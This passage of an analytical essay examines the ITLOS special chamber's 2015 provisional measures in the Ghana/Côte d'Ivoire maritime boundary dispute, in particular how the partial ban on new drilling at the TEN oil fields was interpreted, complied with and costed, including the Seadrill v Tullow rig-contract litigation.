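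Ghana's argument was also less consistent than the chamber's. Brillembourg cited Tullow's estimate of $1–2 billion and a moment later called Ghana's losses unquantifiable, the phrase Pellet seized on. Some of the damage, such as a partner's decision to leave, would have been hard to price. But the larger items were ordinary commercial costs, and Côte d'Ivoire could have offered to cover them.

### Compensation for a mistaken halt

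Ghana pointed out that Côte d'Ivoire had not offered to compensate it if the interim measures proved unjustified. Many national courts require a party that wants an interim injunction to make such a promise, which English lawyers call a cross-undertaking in damages. Ghana quoted Lawrence Collins, an English scholar and judge, who saw "an obvious justice" in holding a state responsible for the damage when it obtains interim measures and then loses. Collins thought a court might even require security in advance.

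The argument is good because an undertaking makes a state think before it asks for a halt. It also gives the judges some evidence of how confident the state is, since a government that expects to win risks little by promising to pay if it loses. Here, an undertaking would also have made the two countries' positions more alike, because each could have sought compensation from the other at the end of the case.

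There are reasons to hesitate before making it a general rule. A poor state with a good claim might be unable to promise billions of dollars, so the protection would go mainly to states that could afford it. The promise would also help little where the danger is to the sea, because a payment to Ghana would not clean up oil from a leaking well.

The chamber limited the possible losses by halting only new drilling. This spared Ghana the cost of stopping existing work, but Ghana and its companies still had to bear the losses from wells they could not drill. None of the chamber's five measures required Côte d'Ivoire to give an undertaking to cover losses, even those caused by the ban.

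### Whether the order rewarded building first

Côte d'Ivoire had warned the judges against this kind of reasoning. Ibrahima Diaby, who opened its case, said that it had held back from drilling in the disputed area while Ghana sped up. According to the ITLOS transcript for the morning of 29 March, he said that accepting Ghana's conduct would amount to saying that "might is right". Under this reasoning, a state can protect itself from a halt by investing so heavily that stopping would be unduly burdensome.

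In April 2015 the TEN project was over 55% complete, according to Petroleum Review's *ITLOS rejects Côte d'Ivoire's request for suspension of E&P in disputed zone*, and Tullow had already drilled all ten wells it needed for first oil. Tullow could therefore obey the ban on new drilling and still begin production on time. A competitor that had drilled nothing would have had to stop completely.

Ghana replied that it had relied on a line both countries had long respected, and had not rushed to create a fait accompli. Pierre Klein, for Ghana, told the judges that the recent licences mostly re-awarded areas that companies had held since the 1970s. He admitted that work had accelerated, which he attributed to the 2007 oil discovery. Ghana also invoked estoppel, a rule that stops a state from going back on a position if another state has relied on it in good faith and would be harmed by the change.

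Ghana also replied that Côte d'Ivoire had protested too late. Ghana signed the agreement for the TEN area in March 2006, and its parliament debated and ratified it in public. Tullow also held licences from Côte d'Ivoire, so the Ivorian government could easily have raised an objection with the company, but it did not write to Tullow and the other operators until September 2011.

The history of the spending supports these replies only in part. Tullow and its partners had put $630 million into TEN by September 2011 and about $3 billion by March 2015, so they spent roughly four-fifths of the money after learning of the Ivorian claim. Ghana answered that contracts and loans already bound the companies by 2011 and that it was too late to turn back. Yet Ghana approved the development plan for TEN in May 2013, 20 months after the letter to the companies and more than four years after Côte d'Ivoire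 had rejected Ghana's line in the boundary talks. Reliance is a far better explanation for Ghana's decision to license the area than for its later decision to build there. In 2017 the chamber also rejected the estoppel argument.

Ghana's complaint that Côte d'Ivoire should have gone to court sooner has a similar flaw, because Ghana's own opt-out prevented such a case until September 2014.

On the other hand, a rule that gave no weight to any investment made after a protest would allow the scenario Sands described, in which a state announces a claim in order to stop its neighbour's work. To avoid rewarding either the builder or the late claimant, judges would have to consider how well founded the protest was and how the builder responded to it, neither of which the chamber examined in 2015.

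The order favoured Ghana, the state that had built first, but this advantage was also limited. It applied only to work already begun and lasted only until the judgment, and Ghana could not add to it by drilling the remaining wells. Ghana's investment gave it no title to the seabed, and the judges could still have drawn the boundary east of TEN and left Côte d'Ivoire with the field.

### A worked example

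A calculation shows how the same doubt about ownership can justify halting new wells but not existing work. The chamber used no formula, and the numbers here are invented.

Let *p* be the probability that Côte d'Ivoire owns the area. If it does, a halt avoids some irreparable harm, *H*. If Ghana owns the area, the halt imposes a cost on Ghana, *C*, for nothing. Stopping may also do damage, *D*, whoever the owner is, for example if an idle well leaks. A halt is then worthwhile if

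*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C* + *D*.

Suppose *p* is 0.4. A new well would cut into untouched seabed, so *H* is large, and postponing the well is fairly cheap and not dangerous. Ongoing drilling has already altered the seabed, so halting it avoids less harm, but stopping is expensive and might cause pollution.

| | New wells | Existing work |
|---|---|---|
| Irreparable harm avoided (*H*) | 100 | 20 |
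| Cost to Ghana (*C*) | 30 | 150 |
| Damage done by stopping (*D*) | 0 | 10 |
| *p* × *H* | 40 | 8 |
| (1 − *p*) × *C* + *D* | 18 | 100 |
| Result | Halt | Continue |

Rearranging the formula gives the probability above which a halt is justified, (*C* + *D*) / (*H* + *C*). This is 30/130, or 23%, for new wells and 160/170, or 94%, for existing work. With these numbers, a judge would reach the chamber's compromise at any probability between 23% and 94%, without needing a precise view of where the boundary lay. This may be why five judges who perhaps disagreed about the merits could all vote for the same measures.

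Mensah's vote is harder to explain with the formula. If he thought the Ivorian claim had, say, a 15% chance, then by the formula he should have let the new wells go ahead. He could reply that the harm to the seabed should be set above 100. More likely, he did not think in probabilities, since he treated plausibility as a threshold that a claim either meets or does not.

The damage done by stopping does not shrink as Côte d'Ivoire's claim grows stronger. If *D* for existing work were 25 instead of 10, it would exceed the harm avoided, and a halt would be a mistake even if Côte d'Ivoire certainly owned the area. A well-supported environmental argument would therefore have been stronger than any of Ghana's financial arguments, but unfortunately the evidence for it was very thin.

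The calculation also puts numbers on Diaby's objection. As a company drills and builds, *C* rises and *H* falls, so the required probability climbs from 23% towards 94%. The company becomes harder to stop without improving its claim to the seabed. Judges could correct for this by ignoring costs the company took on after a serious protest. If they disregarded four-fifths of *C* for existing work, matching the share of TEN's money that came after September 2011, *C* would fall to 30 and the required probability to 80%. Existing work would still continue at a *p* of 0.4, but by a much smaller margin.

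The formula weighs irreparable harm against a cost in money, so somebody has to decide how large a financial loss from delay is justified to prevent a hole in the seabed. This is the hardest step, and it is easy to miss in the arithmetic. The chamber made the same kind of judgment, without stating it, when it found that stopping ongoing work would place an undue burden on Ghana but accepted the burden of barring new drilling.

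### Limiting the amount instead

The chamber sorted activities by kind, separating new drilling from work where drilling had already taken place. A court can also order a partial halt by letting an activity continue but capping its volume, as the ICJ did in August 1972 in two cases that the United Kingdom and West Germany had brought against Iceland.

Iceland was about to extend its exclusive fishing zone from 12 to 50 nautical miles, which would have shut British and West German trawlers out of waters they had fished for decades. The ICJ told Iceland not to enforce the new limit against them until the court could decide whether the extension was lawful. It also capped their annual catch around Iceland at 170,000 tonnes for the British and 119,000 for the West Germans. The trawlers could keep working, and Iceland, which depended heavily on fishing, had some protection for its stocks.

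The ICJ based the ceiling on British catches on the average for 1967 to 1971. The United Kingdom had suggested 185,000 tonnes, the average for the 1960s. Averaging over several years partly solves the first-mover problem, because a fleet that increases its catch just before the case begins raises its allowance only slightly. The 2015 order had no such safeguard, so a well that Tullow finished drilling the day before the order counted as fully as one it had drilled in 2010.

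A ban made more sense for new drilling than a ceiling, because each well would have permanently changed the seabed and might have infringed Côte d'Ivoire's rights. A quota of five new wells a year would have allowed five such changes. A ceiling suits fishing better, because each extra tonne caught does a little more harm and a stock can recover if the fleets leave enough fish behind.

The chamber could have capped production from the existing wells at TEN, or told Ghana to set aside part of the revenue until the judgment. It evidently saw no need, since it had found that money could compensate for lost revenue. But a reserve fund would have ensured that the money was available, and it would have reduced what Ghana stood to gain from having built first. A production cap would have been less attractive, because most of the cost of an offshore field comes before it produces any oil, and the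 operator would have had to cover that cost from a smaller income.

The Icelandic orders were also weak in practice because Iceland did not obey them. It denied that the ICJ had jurisdiction, took no part in the case and kept enforcing its 50-mile limit, and its coastguard cut the nets of British trawlers. In November 1973 the United Kingdom accepted a lower catch, of about 130,000 tonnes a year, in a temporary agreement with Iceland. Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire had both agreed to bring their dispute to the chamber, so its compromise was more likely to be obeyed.

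## What counted as new drilling

The chamber banned new drilling without defining the term. Ghana, the oil companies and Côte d'Ivoire had to work out its meaning from a few phrases in the order, and they did not all agree. When the judges ruled on the question in September 2017, the disputed drilling had been over for more than two years.

### The wording

Three paragraphs of the order matter here:

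| Paragraph | What it does | Key words |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | Gives a reason for refusing a full halt | "ongoing activities conducted by Ghana in respect of which drilling has already taken place" |
| 102 | Concludes what would protect Côte d'Ivoire's rights | "no new drilling" |
| 108(1)(a) | Binds Ghana | "no new drilling either by Ghana or under its control" |

In paragraphs 102 and 108, drilling is something Ghana must prevent in future. In paragraph 99, it has already happened, and the work that follows counts as ongoing because of it. Work can fit both descriptions. A crew that keeps deepening a half-finished well is drilling after the date of the order, but it is also doing work in respect of which drilling has already taken place. This case caused the later dispute. A seismic survey over an untouched block fits neither description, but it is easier to resolve because only paragraph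 108 bound Ghana and a survey is not drilling.

Paragraph 99 also leaves open whether earlier drilling is judged by project, by well or by metre of rock. By April 2015 Tullow had drilled some of its TEN wells but not all of them. If earlier drilling anywhere in a project was enough, Tullow could have drilled the rest, and the ban would have affected only companies that had not yet started. If every metre counted separately, crews would have had to stop in the middle of a hole.

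Judge Mensah's separate opinion partly clarifies what counted as new drilling. As The Business Analyst quoted him, he understood the measure as a ban on "new exploration or exploitation drilling". That would include the wells Tullow meant to produce oil from, as well as wells drilled to look for it.

The order bound Ghana, not the companies, which were not parties to the case. Bankes describes Ghana's obligation as one of due diligence. Ghana could not permit a new well, and if it had already issued a permit, it had to take proper care that the company did not use it.

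### How Ghana applied the ban

On the day of the order, Ghana's representatives announced that the country could keep exploring offshore, grant new concessions, and exploit all the wells already drilled. Tullow was more guarded in public. Its *Ghana and Cote d'Ivoire maritime boundary arbitration update* (2015) told investors that work on TEN was continuing, but that the company would wait for the government to decide how to implement the order. In an email the same day, David Lawrie, Tullow's vice president for West Africa, called it "business as usual".

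That email came out in a London lawsuit. Tullow had hired a rig, the West Leo, from the drilling company Seadrill and later relied on the order to end the contract early. Seadrill sued, and the High Court judgment, *Seadrill Ghana Operations Ltd v Tullow Ghana Ltd* (Teare, 2018), sets out the correspondence between the government and Tullow.

Ghana sent Tullow a copy of the order on 4 May 2015 and invited it to read the text carefully and take appropriate steps to comply. After the two met on 14 May, Tullow asked for written confirmation that it could continue drilling wells it had already started, including NT07, and complete wells it had already drilled. Ghana confirmed both points on 11 June.

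To "spud" a well is to start its hole in the seabed. Ghana and Tullow understood the order to bar anyone from spudding another well in the disputed area, but to let crews finish wells they had spudded before 25 April. Teare reported this as the accepted understanding and did not interpret the order himself. The London judgment is therefore good evidence of what Tullow did, but not strong evidence of what the chamber had meant.

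The Republic of Côte d'Ivoire (2016), in its main written answer in the boundary case, complained that Ghana had only invited the companies to read the order, without giving them "the slightest instruction". The complaint was unfair, since Ghana's letter also asked Tullow to comply. But the letter left the companies to decide what counted as new drilling, and Tullow got a clear answer because it asked for one. That answer came from Ghana's government, which gained from a narrow reading of the ban. None of the order's five measures required Ghana to check its reading with the chamber or with Côte d'Ivoire first.

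### Another well in the same field

Bankes considered a "step-out" well, which a company drills some distance from its discovery to find the edge of the field. He concluded that the order banned such a well unless operations on it had begun before 25 April.

Tullow followed the same rule. It had planned for another rig, the Stena Drillmax, to drill a TEN well called EN10 in June 2015, and for the West Leo to complete it in September 2016. After the order, Tullow removed EN10 from the schedule. If earlier drilling at TEN had made the whole project exempt, Tullow could have drilled the well.

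Tullow's chief executive nevertheless announced that TEN would continue "unencumbered". This was true of the ten wells needed for first oil, but 13 of the 24 wells in the full plan had not been started and had to wait.

### Finishing, repairing and branching a well

Well completion was the least controversial activity, since paragraph 99 would have protected very little if it had excluded this work. Tullow planned to use the West Leo from June 2015 to September 2016 mainly to complete the ten wells for first oil. It had also undertaken to complete a gas well at TEN, TW01, within 24 months of first oil, and both sides in the London case accepted that the order did not prevent that work.

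As a result, the ban barely changed the rig's work at first. The West Leo finished its last job at TEN on 1 October 2016, more than 17 months after the order. Tullow argued in London that the ban had begun only then. Teare disagreed, because the ban had taken effect in May 2015 and had already stopped EN10.

Crews also re-enter finished wells to maintain them, which the industry calls a workover. Teare described two wells at Jubilee, outside the disputed area, where tubing had leaked. Tullow's safety policy required two barriers between a well's contents and the environment, and a crew would have had to replace the tubing to restore the second. *It's a risky business* (2018), a note by HFW, the law firm that acted for Tullow, says Ghana interpreted the order as allowing workovers. That interpretation was sensible, because replacing a leaking tube cuts no new rock, and forbidding it would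 have increased the risk of harm to the sea, which the chamber wanted to avoid.

A side-track is harder to classify. The crew cuts through the side of an existing well and drills a new branch, perhaps to reach a different part of the reservoir. This does not start a new hole in the seabed, so Ghana's rule against spudding would apparently allow it. But the branch could pass through hundreds of metres of untouched rock, and the chamber had banned new drilling because money cannot restore the subsoil. The wording of the three paragraphs does not make clear whether side-tracks were banned, so a company could have tried using one to get around the ban.

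### Pipes, surveys and concessions

Measure (a) did not apply to laying pipes or installing equipment on the seabed, because neither is drilling. This is slightly odd, since Côte d'Ivoire had cited pipes and wellheads as lasting changes to the seabed, and the chamber had accepted its general argument about physical change. But TEN needed pipes and wellheads to produce oil. Contractors kept working, and the project went from just over half complete in April 2015 to about 85% in February 2016. The wording of measure (a) would even have allowed them to install equipment for a well that nobody had yet drilled.

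Bankes thought Ghana could also keep authorizing seismic surveys, provided it respected the separate duty not to aggravate the dispute. Côte d'Ivoire later complained that Ghana had encouraged continued exploration in the Expanded Shallow Water Tano block. The drilling ban covered that exploration only if it involved a new well.

The chamber never ruled on whether granting new concessions broke the order. A licence does not alter the seabed, and the chamber had not adopted the ban on new permits that Côte d'Ivoire requested, so Ghana said on the first day that it could grant more. Côte d'Ivoire later protested that Ghana had done so. Each new licence gives another company an interest in Ghana's winning and could make a settlement harder. If granting one broke the order at all, it broke measure (e), the duty not to aggravate the dispute.

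### Information, monitoring and reports

The other measures applied to the work that continued. Measure (b) restricted the use of unpublished exploration information but did not stop companies from gathering more. Bankes found this surprising, since the chamber had accepted that information in the companies' hands could harm whichever state turned out to own the oil. He also saw no clear reason why the measure covered information from exploration but not from production. It did, however, cover data companies had collected before the order.

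Côte d'Ivoire asked Ghana in July 2015 for a list of the companies that had seen the confidential information. It did not later accuse Ghana of breaking measure (b). A breach would have been hard to detect, because a company could use the information to plan a bid or negotiate a contract without telling anyone.

Measure (c) left Ghana to monitor its own activities. The two countries set up a joint committee of experts on the marine environment. At its first meeting, in Abidjan on 5 and 6 October 2015, Côte d'Ivoire asked for joint visits to the installations and joint sampling. Ghana's experts replied that this was beyond their mandate and referred the request to the two agents, the officials representing the two governments in the case.

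Both countries also had to report on their compliance by 25 May 2015, a month after the order. Ghana reported on that date and attached its letter to the oil companies, but it did not confirm to Tullow that drilling could continue at NT07 until 17 days later. The chamber's president could ask for more information after the first report, and did so in September 2016.

In the meantime, Côte d'Ivoire tried to get the information directly. On 27 July 2015 its agent asked Ghana for:

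- the report that Ghana had requested from the oil companies on 4 May;
- an inventory of the wells and drilling operations as they stood on 25 April, with the companies' daily activity reports since then, especially those for the West Leo;
- the list of companies with access to confidential exploration information.

On the day of that letter, a crew was drilling at NT07. When the two sides discussed the request in Accra on 10 September, Ghana said it did not believe it had to hand over the daily reports. It later told the chamber that Côte d'Ivoire had sought "far more information than was reasonably necessary".

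Ghana supplied the documents on 14 October 2016, three weeks after the president's request and more than 14 months after the drilling at NT07 ended. By then the judges could not have prevented the drilling, even if they had thought that the order forbade it. Requiring Ghana to give notice before drilling anything in the disputed area would have put little burden on it and would have let the chamber consider whether the order allowed the drilling before it began.

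### Whether the ban went too far

Bankes doubted from the start that drilling another well into an already drilled structure did much irreparable harm. He also thought the ban had probably strengthened Côte d'Ivoire's bargaining position considerably.

Bankes's argument concerned a company that had made a discovery but needed more wells before it could produce. Such a company would press Ghana for a way to continue. Until the judgment, Ghana could lawfully allow more drilling only if Côte d'Ivoire agreed, and Côte d'Ivoire could ask for something in return. Ghana's licences might protect it from a lawsuit by the company, but Ghana and the company would both still want the discovery developed. Bankes noted that two years is a long time to leave a costly discovery idle, and he questioned whether the chamber had simply preserved Côte d'Ivoire's rights or had given it an advantage.

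The argument applies best to companies that were still exploring. Tullow could wait more easily, because its ten finished wells allowed TEN to produce its first oil in August 2016. Côte d'Ivoire also seems to have made little use of any advantage it gained. The chamber observed in 2017 that Côte d'Ivoire had asked Ghana to stop work but never to negotiate a provisional arrangement for the area.

Any order would have affected the bargaining, even one that allowed drilling. Each new well would have given Ghana and its companies more to lose from a later halt, which would have made a halt harder for Côte d'Ivoire to obtain. The ban denied Ghana that advantage while the case lasted.

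An exception for structures that companies had already drilled would have answered Bankes's objection about harm. But it would have allowed Tullow to drill most or all of its 13 remaining wells at TEN, while a company with an undrilled block could have drilled none. Companies that had started early would have gained even more from the order than they did. The chamber's rule was also easier to check, because anyone could count wells, while experts might have disagreed about where one geological structure ended and another began.

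### The claim that Ghana broke the order

Côte d'Ivoire formally accused Ghana of breaching the order in April 2016. It argued that breaking an interim order is a wrong in itself, separate from any violation of the rights in dispute. It relied on a December 2015 judgment in which the ICJ found that Nicaragua had breached a 2011 order by digging channels and stationing troops in territory that Costa Rica also claimed. The ICJ had called that finding independent of its ruling on sovereignty. Côte d'Ivoire could therefore win this claim even if the seabed turned out to be Ghana's.

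It alleged breaches of measures (a), (c) and (e): the drilling ban, the monitoring duty and the duty to cooperate. Since it did not yet have the daily reports, much of its evidence came from the press and from Tullow's own announcements. The Republic of Côte d’Ivoire complained that:

- work at TEN had sped up, and the companies had signed new contracts;
- Ghana had granted new concessions elsewhere in the disputed area;
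- Ghana's maritime authority had warned fishermen in January 2016 that Tullow was "engaged in well drilling" at TEN;
- Ghana had asked the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, to restrict traffic around the field without consulting Côte d'Ivoire;
- Ghana had refused to share documents or allow joint inspections.

Much of this concerned work that the chamber had chosen not to stop. Ghana said the new contracts dated from 2013 and 2014, but Côte d'Ivoire replied that Ghana had offered no proof. Keeping ships away from an oil installation is an ordinary safety precaution, though Ghana's request described the area as entirely its own.

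The strongest evidence for new drilling was a discrepancy in the number of wells. In February 2015 Tullow announced that it had drilled all ten wells for the start of production, but in March 2016 it referred to eleven. Côte d'Ivoire inferred that new drilling had taken place in between.

The documents that Ghana handed over in October 2016 identified the eleventh well as NT07. They recorded 15 campaigns of work at TEN by two rigs between 25 April 2015 and 30 September 2016. One was a second phase of drilling at NT07 from 13 July to 5 August 2015, in which the crew drilled continuously for 24 days through nearly 1,400 metres of rock.

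Côte d'Ivoire now defined new drilling as "any action consisting of crushing the rock" that was not already under way on 25 April 2015. Ghana answered that the chamber had banned only new wells, and that NT07 was not new because Ghana had approved it well before the case began and the crew had already drilled it "to a very substantial depth". NT07 was a water injector, a well through which the operator pumps water into the reservoir to help keep up production. Ghana denied that anyone had hurried the work to defeat the order.

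The table shows how the two definitions apply to the main cases. The entries on side-tracks and fracturing rock are inferences, because neither country's definition mentions either practice.

| Work after 25 April 2015 | Ghana's definition: a new well | Côte d'Ivoire's definition: newly crushing rock |
|---|---|---|
| Another well in a known field | Banned | Banned |
| Deepening a well begun earlier | Allowed | Banned unless drilling was under way on 25 April |
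| Completing a drilled well | Allowed | Allowed, except perhaps for fracturing rock |
| Replacing tubing in an old well | Allowed | Allowed |
| Side-tracking an old well | Apparently allowed | Banned |
| Pipes, seismic surveys and concessions | Allowed | Allowed |

Côte d'Ivoire's definition better fitted the purpose of the ban, which the chamber had imposed to prevent permanent changes to the subsoil. Drilling 1,400 metres of new hole changes the subsoil permanently, whoever started the well. Ghana's definition was closer to the wording of paragraph 99. It was also easier to apply, because a well has one starting date but crews may stop and resume drilling several times.

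### The ruling

The chamber decided the claim in paragraphs 647 to 658 of the 2017 ITLOS judgment. It first confirmed that its interim order had been legally binding. Côte d'Ivoire had by then dropped its complaint about monitoring, so only its complaints about drilling and the duty to cooperate remained.

The judges acknowledged in paragraph 650 that drilling had taken place in the disputed area after the order. But in paragraph 651 they described it as drilling "on wells already drilled" and held that paragraphs 99 and 100 of the order covered it as ongoing activity. They concluded in paragraph 652 that Ghana had carried out no new drilling.

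The chamber thus turned its reason for refusing a full halt into an exception to the ban. It had explained in paragraph 99 of the 2015 order why a wider order would be too harsh, and in 2017 it used that paragraph to decide what the narrower order had forbidden. Reading an order in light of its reasons is normal, but paragraph 99 gave only the reasons for letting existing work continue. The judges did not revisit their reasons for banning new wells or explain why the proposed test of crushing rock was wrong.

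The phrase "already drilled" also fits NT07 poorly, because the crew still had 1,400 metres to drill. In effect, a well was exempt once drilling on it had begun. The judges did not say how deep a well had to be by 25 April, and they did not rely on NT07's depth, which Ghana had stressed. A company that had started a well the day before the order and drilled only a few metres could have cited this ruling in its favour, although the judges might have been reluctant to accept that argument.

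The financial reason for letting work continue was weaker for NT07 than for the other ten wells, because TEN did not need it to start producing. The environmental reason may have been stronger, since stopping would have left a half-drilled hole for two years, but the chamber did not discuss it. Ghana's reading was at least reasonable given the wording of paragraph 99, and it would have been harsh to hold Ghana responsible for a breach when the chamber had not defined the key term.

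On cooperation, the chamber noted that Ghana had answered questions at the Accra meeting and later supplied the additional documents. It accepted in paragraph 656 that Ghana had provided everything Côte d'Ivoire asked for only after the president stepped in, but held that this could not reasonably count as a violation. All the judges, including Ronny Abraham, whom Côte d'Ivoire had chosen, rejected the whole breach claim in paragraph 660(7).

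## What the freeze cost and how the case ended

The ban on new drilling lasted 29 months, until the judgment of 23 September 2017. The chamber then drew the boundary almost exactly where Ghana had wanted it, so the ban had delayed wells that Ghana was entitled to drill. Tullow and its partners lost some production because of the ban, though probably less than TEN's spare capacity suggests.

### Production at TEN

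TEN began producing oil on 18 August 2016, on time and on budget, according to Tullow Oil's *TEN delivers first oil on time and on budget* (2016). The production vessel could process 80,000 barrels a day, and Tullow expected output to rise towards that rate by the end of the year.

Production reached only about 50,000. According to Tullow Oil's *Trading Update* (2016), problems with the water injection systems, unrelated to the ban, had slowed the increase.

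In January 2017 Tullow cut its production forecast for the year from 65,000 barrels a day to 50,000, the trade newspaper Upstream reported. Tullow Oil's *Trading Statement and Operational Update* (2017) gave investors two reasons: the company was having trouble managing the pressure in the Enyenra reservoir, and it could not drill new wells until the judgment. The project had produced more than 80,000 barrels a day in a 24-hour test that month, so the existing wells could deliver that much for a short time, but Tullow held them back to protect the reservoir.

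The year went better than Tullow had feared. Tullow Oil's *2017 Full Year Results* (2018) put average output at 56,000 barrels a day, rising above 70,000 in the last three months. Tullow did this with the same 11 wells by adjusting production and water injection. Much of the shortfall could therefore be fixed without new wells.

| Period | TEN output, barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 2016, averaged over the full year | 14,600 |
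| 2017, earlier forecast | 65,000 |
| 2017, forecast after the January cut | 50,000 |
| 2017, actual | 56,000 |
| 2018, forecast | 64,000 |
| 2019, forecast | About 61,000 |
| 2020, forecast | About 49,000 |

For the last two rows, Tullow Oil (2019) reported only its own share of the oil, so the totals are based on the assumption that this share was still about 47%.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the ban's cost. If the ban caused the whole gap between output and capacity in 2017, it held back 24,000 barrels a day, or 8.8 million over the year. If it caused only the shortfall against the earlier forecast, it held back 9,000 a day, or 3.3 million. At an illustrative $50 a barrel, those volumes are worth between $160 million and $440 million in sales. Even the lower figure may be too high, because it includes the effect of the pressure problems at Enyenra, and Tullow could still extract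 the oil later.

A full halt would have held back far more oil. TEN produced about 26 million barrels by the end of 2017, and would have produced none by then if crews had stopped work in April 2015.

It is also unclear how many wells Tullow would have drilled without the ban. The rig schedules Teare examined in the London lawsuit show that, before the order, Tullow had planned to move the West Leo out of the disputed area in October 2016 and keep it at Jubilee until May 2018. Its partners had refused to pay for a second rig, and the price of oil had collapsed. Tullow's David Lawrie testified that the order had a material effect on the plan for 24 wells at TEN, and no doubt it did in the long run. But EN10 was the only well that Tullow removed from its rig schedule because of the order.

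The ban lasted 29 months but led to a gap in drilling of almost three years. Tullow had hoped to resume by the end of 2017, but its partner Kosmos announced in November that work would begin early the next year, according to OE Digital's *TEN development drilling to resume in 2018* (2017). The West Leo had left Ghana by then, so Tullow had to hire another rig, the Maersk Venturer. It started on a production well at Ntomme in March 2018, the trade magazine Offshore (2018) reported.

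Ghana's government earned less from the TEN fields than it had told the chamber to expect. Its finance ministry had forecast a contribution of $2.2 billion in 2017 alone, but *The Ghana-Côte D'Ivoire Maritime Boundary Dispute* (Tsikata, 2022) puts government revenue from the fields at about $1 billion from 2016 to the end of 2020. Fui Tsikata was one of Ghana's lawyers, so he had no motive to understate the figure. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, but the difference is large enough to suggest that Ghana overstated what a full halt would cost its budget.

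Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the companies that were still exploring. Tsikata, writing years after the ban ended, notes that other discoveries in the area had still not reached production, so the ban was at most one reason for the delay.

### The West Leo contract

The best-documented cost of the period is the bill for the West Leo rig, though the ban turned out not to be the main reason for it. Tullow had hired the rig from Seadrill until June 2018 at about $600,000 a day. By the end of 2016, similar rigs cost $150,000 to $200,000 a day, so Tullow had a strong motive to end the contract early.

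Tullow needed government approval for the wells it planned to drill at Jubilee from October 2016. Ghana rejected the first version of Tullow's plan in December 2015, partly because of the proposed gas price. In February 2016, engineers found a damaged bearing in the turret around which Jubilee's production vessel turns. The fault sharply limited how much oil the vessel could process, and the repair was expected to cost $335 million. Teare found that the government put off approving new wells because of the fault.

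By October the West Leo had finished its work at TEN and had no approved wells to drill at Jubilee. Tullow stopped paying for the rig and invoked force majeure, a contract term that excuses a party from performing when a listed event beyond its control prevents it from doing so. The listed events included a "[d]rilling moratorium imposed by the government". Tullow could end the contract if such an event prevented performance for 60 days in a row, and it did so on 1 December. The rig had already sailed to Las Palmas in the Canary Islands, where Seadrill, unable to find other work for it, laid it up.

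Tullow's internal emails looked bad. Some staff had called the idea of ending the contract "Project Voldemort", after the Harry Potter villain, and one executive had asked whether Tullow could use the order to declare force majeure "with a bit of manipulation". Teare was not surprised that a company paying three or four times the market rate had looked for a way out of the contract. He did not decide the case on motive, because Tullow could be entitled to rely on the clause even if its reason for doing so was selfish.

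Teare accepted that Ghana's letter to Tullow about the order amounted to a government moratorium. But he found two effective causes for the rig's lack of work. The moratorium had prevented new wells at TEN, and the government's failure to approve the Jubilee plan had prevented them at Jubilee. The missing approval was by far the greater obstacle to Tullow's plans, and it was not a listed event.

The clause excused a failure only "if and to the extent that" a listed event had caused it. Teare read this to mean that the event had to be the sole effective cause. Otherwise, Tullow could have used the moratorium to escape a loss it would have suffered anyway.

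Tullow would have lost even if the clause had applied, because it had not used reasonable endeavours to get around the moratorium. Teare relied on an example from a 1963 House of Lords case about a shipper who has agreed to send wheat, barley or flour. If the shipper can't send wheat, the duty to send one of the others remains. Tullow likewise had to look for other work for the rig, even if that work was less profitable. Teare identified four jobs it could have done:

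- repair two leaking wells at Jubilee, at a cost of $50–60 million each;
- complete a third well at Jubilee;
- complete the gas well TW01 at TEN.

Tullow had recommended the last two jobs to its partners in 2016, so it could not easily argue in court that they were pointless.

Teare took a different view of EN13, a TEN well that would have cost $60 million to complete. The order allowed this work, but the ban still held it up, because EN13 was of little use without a second well, EN12, which Tullow could not drill. If Côte d'Ivoire won the boundary case, EN12 might never be drilled and the money spent on EN13 would be wasted. He therefore held that Tullow could reasonably leave EN13 unfinished.

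### Who paid

Seadrill had claimed $277.4 million. Under the contract, Tullow could end the hire for its own convenience by paying 60% of the daily rate for the remaining days, which came to roughly $200 million. It also owed 95% of the rate for the time the rig was on standby, and some tax. Tullow Oil's *High Court judgment Seadrill vs Tullow Ghana Ltd* put the fees due after the ruling at about $254 million. Seadrill's law firm, Haynes Boone, gave a figure of $273 million plus interest and legal expenses in *Haynes and Boone CDG Win $273 Million Judgment in Offshore Drilling Dispute* (2018).

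Tullow expected its partners to share the bill, but Kosmos Energy refused, arguing that the partners' operating committee had never approved the rig contract. Arbitrators ruled for Kosmos in July 2018, so it did not have to pay its $50.8 million share, as reported in World Oil's *Result of Arbitration between Tullow Oil and Kosmos Energy* (2018). Kosmos also recovered $12.9 million in disputed charges from Tullow.

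The $254 million was only partly a result of the chamber's order. If the turret had not failed, the West Leo would probably have moved to Jubilee as planned, and Seadrill would have lost almost nothing. The ban contributed because a company with two fields can normally move a rig to one when the other is closed. With TEN closed to new wells, the fault at Jubilee left the rig with little to do.

The case also shows how the cost of a partial freeze can fall on companies that the judges never heard from. The chamber ordered Ghana to act, Ghana instructed Tullow, and Tullow tried to pass the loss to Seadrill and then part of it to Kosmos. Whether each company had to pay depended on private contracts, most signed before the dispute reached any court. Seadrill was protected because its contract let Tullow use the rig in two fields. Under the same clause, a contractor hired only to drill new wells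 at TEN would have had a much weaker case, because the ban could have been the sole reason it had no work.

### Where the boundary fell

The chamber used the method that international courts now generally follow for maritime boundaries. It:

1. chose base points on the two coasts and drew a provisional equidistance line from them;
2. asked whether any relevant circumstance required it to move the line;
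3. checked that the resulting shares of the sea were not grossly out of proportion to the lengths of the two coasts.

The chamber found no reason to move the line. Côte d'Ivoire had pointed to a 1985 arbitration between Guinea and Guinea-Bissau, in which the arbitrators had not used equidistance, but islands and inlets break up that coast. The chamber described the coasts of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire as "straight rather than indented".

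Côte d'Ivoire also argued that equidistance would give Ghana too much of the oil. The judges doubted this and held that it would not matter even if true, because "[m]aritime delimitation is not a means for distributing justice". They would consider departing from geography only in an extreme case, such as a boundary likely to have catastrophic effects on a population's livelihood.

Two of Ghana's lawyers, whose figures Tsikata quotes, compared the result with the line Ghana had claimed:

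| Zone | Change in Ghana's area, km² |
|---|---|
| Territorial sea, nearest the coast | −7 |
| From there to 200 nautical miles | +110 |
| Continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles | −22.5 |
| Total | +80.5 |

Côte d'Ivoire therefore won 29.5 square kilometres of a disputed area of at least 27,000, or about 0.1%, and all of TEN stayed with Ghana. Part of the boundary ran slightly to the west of Ghana's claim. The small differences between the boundary and that claim came mainly from the choice of base points and the place where the line met the shore. On the second point, the chamber preferred Côte d'Ivoire's method, which extended the direction of the land boundary to the sea.

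### Tacit agreement and estoppel

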